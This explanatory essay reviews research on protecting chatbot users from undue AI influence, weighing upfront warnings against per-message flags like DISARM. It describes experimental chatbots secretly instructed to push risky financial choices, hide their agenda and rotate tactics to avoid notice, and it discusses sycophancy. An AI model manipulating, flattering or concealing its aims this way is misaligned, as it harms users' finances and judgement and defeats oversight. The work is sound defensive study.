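# In-conversation interventions and upfront warnings against undue AI influence

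## What counts as undue influence, and the two ways of guarding against it

Upfront warnings and in-conversation interventions are two ways a chat interface can guard against undue influence by an AI system. An upfront warning is a notice that people see before the conversation starts, and it sometimes stays on screen as an unchanging banner. An in-conversation intervention acts on individual exchanges during the conversation, for example by marking a reply as manipulative or making the user answer a question before reading further.

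Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, ran an experiment in which people asked a chatbot everyday questions. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to steer the user. One question was "Should I start investing?", and the researchers tracked how far people came to agree that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, later adapted the same kind of chatbot. When people asked about managing their money, it nudged them towards high-risk decisions. The researchers also instructed it never to reveal that it had an agenda.

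Suppose someone with a few thousand dollars in savings asks a chatbot whether to invest. The first reply praises them for thinking ahead. The second mentions inflation but not what happens to investors who need their money back in a bad year. By the fourth, the chatbot is saying that people in the user's position are already buying a volatile fund and that the opportunity won't last. Every sentence could be true, but the user ends up more willing to take risks than before and would struggle to explain why.

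With an upfront warning, this person would first read that the assistant is an AI, that it can make mistakes and that its answers are not financial advice. A bolder designer might add that the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on the funds it recommends. Either way, the designer would have written the warning before the conversation began, and so could not have mentioned the line about the opportunity that won't last.

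A per-turn intervention can act on a particular reply. In DISARM, an interface built by Smith and colleagues, a small tag under a manipulative reply shows the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic, and describes the hidden aim it may serve. Here, DISARM would highlight the phrase about the vanishing opportunity and label the tactic as scarcity. Another per-turn design might hold back the fourth reply until the user typed how much money they could afford to lose.

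### Where persuasion becomes undue

Influence is undue when a person's belief or choice changes because of hidden aims, flattery, selective evidence or error, rather than reasons they would accept on inspection. The size of the change doesn't matter. A chatbot that compared the saver's interest rate with inflation, explained the chance of a loss and then recommended a cheap index fund might influence the saver as much as the one selling the volatile fund, but the saver wouldn't need protection from it.

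Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a similar distinction. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Shen and colleagues look for three marks of manipulation, though they do not require all three at once: the influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people think or feel, and the manipulator tailors it to the individual. They also treat whether influence is manipulative separately from whether it is wrong, and some of their chatbots had hidden aims that were good for the user. Undue influence is broader than manipulation because it includes unplanned flattery and mistakes.

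The phrase "would accept on inspection" makes the definition hard to apply, because people inspect very little during a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation from their AI persuaders, in conversations that typically lasted around 14 minutes. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A user's feeling that they heard good reasons is therefore poor evidence that the reasons were good.

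Experimenters mostly get around this by giving the chatbot an aim that is bad for the user and counting any movement towards it as undue. That works well for the statement about high-risk investments. It works less well for another statement Shen and colleagues used, that AI tools in education can benefit learning, because a person might reasonably come to believe it after an honest conversation.

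### Hidden agendas, sycophancy and honest error

Bad influence can come from several places, and a protection that works against one may do nothing about another.

A system has a hidden agenda when whoever builds or deploys it has given it an aim that users don't know about. Shen and colleagues tested five types: making users dependent on the chatbot, promoting productivity over well-being, extracting personal data, selling things, and shaping opinions. Users' own impressions do little to help them detect such an aim. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Compared with people who talked to the version arguing against the conspiracy, those who talked to the version arguing for it rated its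 arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and their trust in AI rose more.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when this is not warranted. It can arise unintentionally. As Smith and colleagues point out, training that rewards the responses people prefer can reward agreeable ones. Suppose the saver had opened by announcing a plan to put everything into one cryptocurrency. A sycophantic chatbot would call the plan bold, and the saver would keep a belief that an honest answer might have changed. Comparing the saver's beliefs before and after the conversation would miss this harm, because the belief stayed the same.

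A chatbot can also mislead a user by mistake, as when it gets a tax limit wrong or invents a fund's past returns and the user acts on it. Following AI advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone may doubt a chatbot and still follow its advice to save time. The paper's examples include lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that do not exist.

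These differences affect what a warning should contain. A notice about the operator's aims can help only if the operator has an aim to disclose and is willing to admit it. Software that looks for manipulative wording might catch false urgency, but it would miss a wrong tax limit stated calmly. Displaying the model's confidence might help with the tax limit, but it would do little against the commission-earning chatbot, because the model's confidence can be high for every fact it selects. Much of the evidence on flags comes from experiments with hidden agendas, and those results may not hold for flattery or mistakes.

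### Measuring the change

Researchers usually measure influence by belief shift, which is a person's rating of a claim after the conversation minus their rating before it, typically on a scale from 0 to 100. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, people rated a statement, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with the chatbot, and rated the statement again. A saver who rated a statement about high-risk investing at 40 before the conversation and 55 after it would have a belief shift of 15.

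One such number means little by itself. People's ratings vary when they answer the same question twice, and some people change their minds just because they spent ten minutes thinking about the topic. In Shen and colleagues' data, individual shifts had a median close to zero and a standard deviation of about 22 points. Researchers therefore need a control group, and which kind they use depends on what they want to find out.

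Researchers measure how persuasive a chatbot is by comparing its persuasive conversations with ones that have no persuasive purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether AI dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs, the control group discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. Subtracting the control group's shift in views from the treatment group's gives the effect of the persuasion.

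To find out whether a protection works, both groups have to meet the same manipulative chatbot, and only one of them gets the protection. The result often appears as a percentage:

percent reduction = 100 × (average shift without protection − average shift with protection) ÷ average shift without protection

Suppose four unprotected savers shift towards the risky view by 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, an average of 15, and four protected savers shift by 20, 10, 0 and −10, an average of 5. The protection has cut the average shift by 10 points, or 67%. But the percentage doesn't show that one protected saver still moved 20 points towards the risky view. It also doesn't show how large the shift was to begin with, since a cut from 3 points to 1 is also 67%.

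The choice of denominator can also change the percentage. Suppose a third group had chatted about cats and dogs, and its ratings had still risen by 3 points. The manipulation would then account for 12 points without the protection and 2 with it, a reduction of 83%. The gap between the first two groups is 10 points on either calculation.

Smith and colleagues reported that DISARM's disclosures reduced the average shift towards the chatbot's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points among 250 unprotected participants to 3.3 among the 238 who saw the disclosures. Participants chose from topics they had initially given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the movement in either group. Random assignment prevents this from biasing the 12-point difference between the groups. The 78% figure is less reliable because it also depends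 on the size of the unprotected group's shift, and without a neutral conversation for comparison we can't tell how far off it is. The protected group's shifts also had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so quite a few people may have moved a long way despite the low average.

Belief shift also doesn't capture whether a protected person would turn down good advice as well as bad, which matters to users. Researchers assess this with separate measures of appropriate reliance.

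### How much AI systems move people

In experiments, AI's effects are large by the standards of political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about UK policy questions. In the first two of their four studies, AI persuaders moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters who had cash prizes and paid time to prepare. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Costello and colleagues used one version of GPT-4o to raise belief in conspiracy theories by 13.7 points and, with opposite instructions, to lower it by 12.1.

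AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviours. In the fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who talked with an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had a neutral conversation.

Much of this persuasive effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

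There is also the question of whether anybody has such conversations outside a paid study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is the equivalent of 1 percentage point against 21. (These are shares of people taking a side, so they do not compare directly with points on a 0–100 slider.)

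Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments. For politics, this seems a fair reading of the evidence.

That result applies less well to the saver. Velez and colleagues tested a covert chatbot that had to wait for a political topic to come up and then argue against a view the person already held. Someone who asks whether to invest has already raised the topic, wants an answer, and may have no firm opinion to defend. Smith and colleagues studied hidden agendas under roughly those conditions, and their unprotected participants shifted by 15 points in a single session. They also fixed the topic and required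 at least seven messages, so ordinary advice-seeking probably produces a smaller shift. But undue influence seems much more likely to succeed when someone asks for specific advice than when they make occasional remarks about economic policy over several weeks, and requests for advice are where protection is most needed.

### Four differences between a warning and a flag

"Upfront or per-turn?" sounds like a question about timing. In practice the designs that carry these names differ in at least four ways:

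- **Timing:** the intervention comes before the conversation, during it or after it. Costello and colleagues used an "after" design when they told misled participants about the deception and had a second AI conversation correct the false claims.
- **Repetition:** people see it once, constantly, or afresh at each turn.
- **Specificity:** its content is general, or it concerns the message at hand.
- **Effort:** people can simply read it (or ignore it), or they have to respond before going on.

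Four common designs differ on these dimensions as follows.

| Design | Timing | Repetition | Specificity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on an opening screen | Before | Once | General | Passive, or one click |
| Banner above the chat | Before and during | Constant | General | Passive |
| Flag on a message | During | Each time a reply triggers it | About this message | Passive |
| Forced reply, such as giving one's own answer first | During | Each turn, or at chosen moments | About this question | Requires a response |

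The disclaimer and the flag differ in three columns. If an experiment finds that flags protect people better than disclaimers, the reason could be that the flag arrived at the right moment, that people saw it several times, or that it pointed to a particular sentence. Only the first reason concerns timing, and a designer who prefers to warn people at the start could still use repetition and specificity, at least in part. General notices also vary in how specific they are. An identity label states only that the user is dealing with an AI or with AI-generated content. An intent disclosure states what the AI has been set up to achieve, and perhaps by what method, so a notice about commissions on funds can be fairly specific even before the conversation starts. An interface could also repeat a vague sentence about AI mistakes under every reply, which would make it a per-turn intervention with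 the content of a disclaimer.

Real systems mix these features further. DISARM shows one compulsory notice after the chatbot's third reply, followed by a short tutorial. It then adds passive tags to manipulative replies, and users can open a fuller explanation. Smith and colleagues compared the whole package with no intervention, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which part produced the effect. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would have to show people the same sentence the same number of times, with the same demand on their attention, and vary only when it appears.

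## The case for warning people before the conversation

A notice on an opening screen is the easiest of these protections to build. Someone writes a few sentences once, and the interface shows them to every user. The notice needs no detector (software that judges from the text of a conversation whether a message is manipulative), so there are no false alarms, and the conversation runs without interruption. It also doesn't require the chatbot's maker to cooperate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, put their notices on the survey pages before and around the chat, and the server running the chatbot received no information about who had seen which notice.

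A legislature can also require a notice, and an inspector can check for it by opening the page. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A law requiring providers to catch manipulation as it happens would first have to define manipulation precisely enough for software to detect it.

None of this matters if people who read the notice are persuaded just as much as they would have been without it. Older research on persuasion gives reasons to expect that a warning will reduce the effect, and in August and September 2026 two research teams reported tests of this in conversations with persuasive chatbots.

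### What people do with a warning

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how consumers learn about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and how they use this knowledge to cope. Someone who has bought a few used cars knows that the seller wants to close the sale that day and may invent another interested buyer. But this knowledge only helps people who realise they are dealing with a seller.

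Suppose a chatbot tells the saver who asked about investing that people in the same position are already buying a volatile fund. The saver would take this as information about the market if they assumed the chatbot was neutral. A warning that the company behind it earns a commission on the fund lets them recognize the claim as a sales technique and apply what they already know about selling, as they would in a car showroom, even though the warning tells them nothing more about the fund itself.

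Psychologists call advance notice of a persuasion attempt a forewarning, and were running experiments on it by the early 1960s. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled the results. In 17 studies, researchers warned some people but not others before giving them all a message that argued against their existing view. The people who were warned changed their attitudes 0.38 standard deviations less on average (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). If ratings on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference would be about 9.5 points.

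The content of the warning hardly mattered. Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade reduced attitude change by 0.45 standard deviations, those that gave the topic and the position reduced it by 0.42, and those that included all three reduced it by 0.39.

Warnings most likely work because people start arguing back, sometimes before the message arrives. In two experiments from 1977, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo warned people about a coming message and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. Wood and Quinn cite this work as evidence that warned people think of points against the message and in favour of their own view. The warnings reduced attitude change by 0.74 and 0.75 standard deviations, about twice the average reduction.

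When other researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, the protection disappeared. In one experiment, warned people who could think undisturbed changed their attitudes by 0.69 standard deviations less than unwarned people, while those given a distracting task changed theirs about as much as unwarned people. Two more experiments showed a sharper contrast, though all three had small groups.

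A rival explanation is reactance, the urge to resist when someone threatens one's freedom to decide. If reactance were the main cause, warnings that mentioned an intent to persuade should have been the most effective. The figures were similar for all three types of warning, which is evidence against this explanation.

If warnings work by prompting people to counterargue, they should work best when people have a reason to think hard. Six experiments compared topics that mattered a lot to people with topics that mattered less. In some, researchers told students that a new university policy would start either at once or years later. In five of the six, the warning produced more resistance when the topic mattered more. Warnings may therefore help the saver, who is deciding about their own money, more than someone who asks a chatbot an idle question while doing something else.

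Warnings can also shift people's attitudes before the message arrives. In another 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before any message, people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn think people do this to protect their self-image, since nobody can talk you into a view you already hold. The shift was large (0.71) when people expected an expert and absent when they expected a peer. It mostly vanished if the experimenter cancelled the message, and warned people resisted the message when it did arrive. Still, designers have some reason not to stress the AI's expertise and persuasiveness in a notice.

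Even a good warning doesn't remove all of a message's persuasive effect. In seven studies that included a group who never received the message, warned people ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group did, though the results varied too much between studies for this figure to be firm.

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, goes further than forewarning. It is named after vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. Lu, Hu and colleagues, in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, divide the treatment into two parts. In the first, called threat, people learn that someone may attack what they believe, which motivates them to defend it. In the second, called refutation, they meet a weak version of the attack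 and an answer to it.

For the saver, the threat would be a notice that a chatbot may push risky products. The refutation might be "You may hear that an offer is about to close. Ask why a good ten-year investment would be a bad one next month." An ordinary warning contains the threat but little or no refutation, so people have to come up with their own answers.

### A few sentences about an AI's motives

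*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence warning on 3,208 Americans. It warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants rated their attitudes, saw either the warning or no warning, had at least three exchanges with a chatbot trying to change their minds, and rated their attitudes again.

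In the first experiment, 1,992 participants discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The outcome measure combined four ratings on denser housing and zoning with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100, one that fights gentrification or one that promotes mixed-use housing and zoning reform.

In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to xAI's Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. One group saw the general warning, and another saw the same text plus a statement that this AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the question they were about to discuss.

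Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The reduction was 2.06 points on a 0–100 scale (0.73 to 3.40).

These two figures don't match as well as they seem to. People without a warning moved 8.42 points on average, and 2.06 is about 24% of that. The mismatch arises because Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each of 32 comparisons (two persuasion styles in the first experiment, and 15 topics with two warnings each in the second) and then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. An average of percentages can differ a lot from one average divided by another.

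The 8.42-point base is also uncertain. The chatbot mostly argued against people's starting views, so the figure may include the same drift in extreme ratings as the DISARM results. The two-point difference between warned and unwarned people avoids both problems. It's firm evidence that the warning helped, but the effect is more modest than "roughly one-half" suggests.

The specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.86). Perhaps people could tell from the chatbot's first reply which side it was on, so they learned nothing new from the extra sentence. But each estimate had a margin of error of more than three points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two. The similar results are still consistent with Wood and Quinn, who found that details about topic and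 position added nothing to the effect of a plain warning of intent.

Orchinik and Rand also checked whether the warning had simply made people distrust AI. Average trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69, so a large loss of trust looks unlikely, but people might still report the same trust while following less of an AI's good advice.

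### Naming the AI and naming its aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the notice that EU law now requires with a more revealing one. In late July 2026 they had 1,500 UK adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without mentioning that goal. It was the same for everyone, and only the notices differed.

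| Group | What people saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the messages came from an AI | 13.1 points |
| Intent disclosure | The same card with the chatbot's goal, method and instructions added, and a banner about its instructions to change people's opinions | 6.3 points |

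People who saw a card had to stay on it for at least ten seconds. The intent disclosure included the exact policy the chatbot would argue for, part of its actual instructions, and the fact that it would not admit to persuading.

The identity label had no measurable effect. A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small to detect one, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they set 3.7 points as the smallest difference they would treat as meaningful, then tested whether the results ruled out a difference that large. They estimated the difference between the label group and the group with no notice at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval is well within the 3.7-point limit, which is good evidence that the label's effect was small or zero. The label's effect was also close to zero on how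 warmly people felt about the chatbot and how manipulative they found it.

The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), and the estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues. People who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), so the reduction didn't come from people giving up on the conversation.

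The warned group's answers afterwards fit the idea that warned people argue back. Compared with the label group, they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points, which included looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, disagreeing in their heads, and thinking of information on the other side. Anger stayed low and did not rise significantly, which is slight further evidence against reactance. People gave these answers after reporting their final attitudes, so the answers can't prove that counterarguing caused the smaller shift.

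The disclosure also made people find the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. Each shift was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The identity label had neither effect.

Naming the AI failed where naming a motive worked, partly because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Asked afterwards, 98–99% of people in every group said so, including the group that had seen no label, although 29.5% of that group wrongly remembered seeing one. People who saw the label had noticed it, and 97.8% of them recalled it correctly. But knowing that a machine wrote a sentence gives people no particular reason to argue with it, because a machine can be a neutral source of information, and people argue back when they think someone wants something from them.

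However, even people who saw no notice had been told that the chat came from a campaign in favour of the policy, and they still moved 12.6 points. They may not have connected the campaign's aim with the helpful-sounding facts on their screens. Or people who saw the disclosure may have been struck most by its admission that the chatbot would hide what it was doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the goal, the method and the concealment together, so their results can't separate these explanations.

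This also reconciles the two teams' results. Orchinik and Rand found no benefit from a more specific warning, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a large one. But even Orchinik and Rand's general warning mentioned that someone can prompt an AI to persuade, so both of their warnings raised the question of motive, unlike the identity label. A notice's effect seems to depend mostly on whether it gives people a reason to suspect an aim.

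Spelling out the aim in detail may make a warning more effective. The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by nearly seven points, compared with two or three for Orchinik and Rand's warnings. But it also came with a ten-second wait and a banner that stayed visible throughout the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had also picked issues on which earlier research had found AI especially persuasive, so there was more persuasion to prevent.

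### Training people in advance

Prebunking, a longer version of the upfront approach, teaches people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it. It grew out of inoculation theory. Designers can't predict every false claim, but they can predict that many will use fear, false urgency or selective evidence, and teaching people about these tactics partly makes up for not knowing the specific claims. Most of the research is about news and social media posts.

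A good test has to distinguish getting better at telling true from false from becoming more suspicious of everything. Suppose someone reads ten true and ten false headlines and marks six of the false ones and two of the true ones as false. After training, they mark eight of the false ones. If they still mark only two of the true ones, they have become better at telling true from false. If they now mark four of the true ones, they may only have become more suspicious. Counting only the false headlines people catch would make both results look equally successful.

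Stafford describes the resulting dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*. In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier prebunking experiments and concluded that the training had made people more suspicious without making them more accurate. An independent team collected new data in 2024 and found the same pattern.

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that prebunking games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

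That is much more data than the critics had, but Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes the method. If the group's examples of misinformation were unrealistically easy to spot, every experiment would share that flaw, and running more of them wouldn't fix it. He moved towards thinking that prebunking works but remained uncertain, which seems about right.

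Results from simulated social media feeds are mixed. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK real misinformation posts and measured how much they engaged with them. Inoculating people beforehand reduced engagement more than tagging the posts as "false" did. This is one of the few studies that directly compare preparing people in advance with flagging content on the spot. However, a bare "false" tag is a weak flag because it doesn't explain what is wrong with the post.

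Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) were less encouraging in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They distinguish recognising a manipulation technique when a researcher asks about it from noticing it unprompted while scrolling. The saver would need to notice, without being asked, that the chatbot's last reply used false urgency. One response is to pair the training with an accuracy prompt, a brief reminder to consider whether something is true.

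An AI system can also do the teaching. For *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a website called MindFort, where a chatbot named Forty presents misconceptions and pushes people to find evidence against them. They recruited 65 people and analysed the results of 61.

Each person worked through four topics, three on health and one on protecting nature, with a different treatment for each: talking to Forty, reading an essay that supported the truth, writing rebuttals, or doing no preparation. They then read convincing misinformation that included misused citations, and rated on a 15-point scale how certain they still were of the truth.

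Participants who had no preparation lost an average of 2.18 points of certainty after the misinformation. The average drop was 1.8 points for those who had read beforehand, 1.62 for those who had written and 0.5 for those who had talked to Forty. The difference between Forty and no preparation was statistically significant, but the differences between Forty and the other two treatments were not.

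Szabó and colleagues then adjusted each score for how far the same person had fallen with no preparation, and Forty now came out significantly ahead of reading and writing. But subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores can't change the gap between any two of their treatments, so the stronger result must come from something else in the analysis, such as which outliers the researchers removed. When they fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, no treatment was significantly better than doing nothing.

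Forty also carries a risk that a written notice doesn't, because it begins by arguing for the false claim. One participant reported losing a little confidence in a true belief. From the very start of the lesson to the end, certainty fell by 0.54 points with the essay and 1.35 with Forty, although that difference wasn't significant either. MindFort shows that people will take part in this sort of training and some enjoy it. It is still unclear whether the training protects them better than a page of text, and nobody in the study faced a persuasive chatbot afterwards.

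### Short sessions, political topics and operators who lie

The evidence for upfront warnings comes from single sittings. Orchinik and Rand required three exchanges, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two to six, and both studies measured attitudes immediately afterwards. The older forewarning studies in Wood and Quinn all gave their warnings within 15 minutes of the expected message. These conditions are very different from those of a saver who discusses investments with the same chatbot every few days for a year.

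Over a year, the saver could forget the warning or stop noticing it. Forgetting is the easier problem to address, because an interface can show its notice at the start of every session with little effort. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments in which researchers followed 11,759 Americans to see how inoculation fades and whether later reminders make it last longer.

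But people also learn to ignore warnings they see repeatedly, as many do with cookie banners. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that their disclosure may weaken as users get used to it, and their experiment was too short to test this. However, the experiment may also understate what a warning can do, because participants had to chat for at least two rounds. In ordinary life, someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can close the window.

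Both teams also tested political topics, on which people tend to have opinions and have usually heard the other side. If warnings work by making people argue back, they should work less well on subjects where people have no counterarguments. The saver, for example, may strongly suspect that the chatbot is selling something without knowing what is wrong with the fund.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer some evidence against this worry. They found no sign that the disclosure's effect depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand, so people don't seem to need an opposing opinion to benefit. But even their undecided participants could draw on general knowledge about public policy. Orchinik and Rand caution that their own results may not extend to factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. Some warnings have also failed against sycophancy and sponsored advice.

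The hardest problem for intent disclosure is that the operator writes it. A company that gives its chatbot a hidden sales target is unlikely to disclose it voluntarily, and people's wish to penalize the honest campaign gives it another reason not to. A false notice, such as an assurance that the assistant has no commercial aims, might be worse than none if it made people less wary, though neither team tested this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. That would help against companies that regulators can reach but do little about a covert influence campaign run from abroad.

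Someone could have prompted any language model to persuade, so a browser, a phone maker or a school can show a general warning about this without asking the operator anything. But the same warning appears above honest and dishonest chatbots, so it doesn't help people tell them apart.

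## The case for flagging influence as it happens

A general warning covers every reply equally, so users have to work out which replies to doubt. That is hard when most of what a manipulative chatbot writes is useful. The saver who asked about investing might get a clear explanation of inflation, an accurate description of an index fund, and one sentence of false urgency. Doubting the whole reply would mean losing the useful information, while trusting all of it would mean accepting the false urgency. An interface can flag the misleading sentence, but only after the chatbot has written it.

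### Why nobody can mark the bad message in advance

The chatbot in the DISARM trial shows how varied steering can be. Smith and colleagues instructed it to plan each reply before writing it, using at most one manipulative tactic and serving at most one hidden incentive. It could not serve the same incentive twice in a row, had to drop any tactic or incentive after three uses, and eased off when the user resisted. A saver who had learned to watch for false scarcity might see flattery in the next reply and an appeal to authority two replies later. The researchers wrote these rules to keep the chatbot unpredictable, and an operator who wanted to avoid notice could do the same.

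Manipulative replies can also appear among helpful ones, so users may not know in advance which to check, as Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Watchdog*.

A chatbot's responses also depend on who is using it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without this history. They took the scenarios from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and they counted a response as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the poster was at fault.

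Giving the model a short profile of the user, drawn from the history, increased sycophancy by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Meta's Llama 4 Scout or for GPT-5.1, the most recent of the five, so newer models may not share the problem. With models that do, two people can ask the same question and only one of them will be flattered, and someone writing a single notice for all users can't know which one.

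People are also bad at noticing this for themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty models, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice with the chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions, compared with 3% with the other. Yet 17 of the 24 didn't notice that one was more agreeable. Some blamed themselves, including one who attributed their poor results to asking uninformed questions.

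The researchers made the contrast between the chatbots unusually sharp and told students to begin by stating their own theories, so ordinary use probably does less damage. The students' failure to notice the influence is still a good reason to flag it, because people can't argue against influence that just feels like being right.

### DISARM as a user meets it

Suppose the saver opens a chat window with DISARM running and asks whether to start investing. The first three replies arrive unmarked, as in an ordinary chatbot. Then a notice appears in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifying the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. Tags also appear under any earlier replies that used a tactic, so the saver can see that the pressure began during exchanges that felt normal.

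After a short tutorial, the saver can carry on chatting and decide when to look further. New manipulative replies get a tag that takes a second to read. Every reply also has a "Scan" button, which shows the highlighted phrase, the tactic, the hidden aim and a sentence on how the tactic may work on a reader. Scanning one reply also highlights every other reply that used the same type of pressure and dims the rest, so the saver can scroll back and see how long the pressure has been going on.

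A running summary covers the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues modelled it on a nutrition label. It shows the share of replies that used a tactic, an overall influence level, the tactics and types of pressure, and how many replies served each hidden incentive. It ends with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done. The summary shrinks to a small button in the corner, which grows and wiggles when another manipulative reply arrives. It opens in full when the conversation ends.

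The summary can reveal a pattern that no single tag would. One mention of a fund's past returns may be innocent, but if the summary shows that six of eight replies served the aim of selling that fund, the saver learns something about the chatbot itself. DISARM doesn't suggest replies or recommend leaving, so the saver decides what to do.

### What twelve interviews changed

Much of this design came from testing a prototype on 12 people. Each chatted with an early version of the manipulative agent over Zoom, then reviewed the conversation with a researcher and explained which flags they had opened or ignored.

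The prototype had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic and incentive so far, with excerpts. People rarely used it, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. Smith and colleagues removed the panel and based the summary on a simpler one-page report that had previously appeared only at the end. They kept the tags, which people liked because they took no effort. One participant had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and learned from the tag what the tactic was called.

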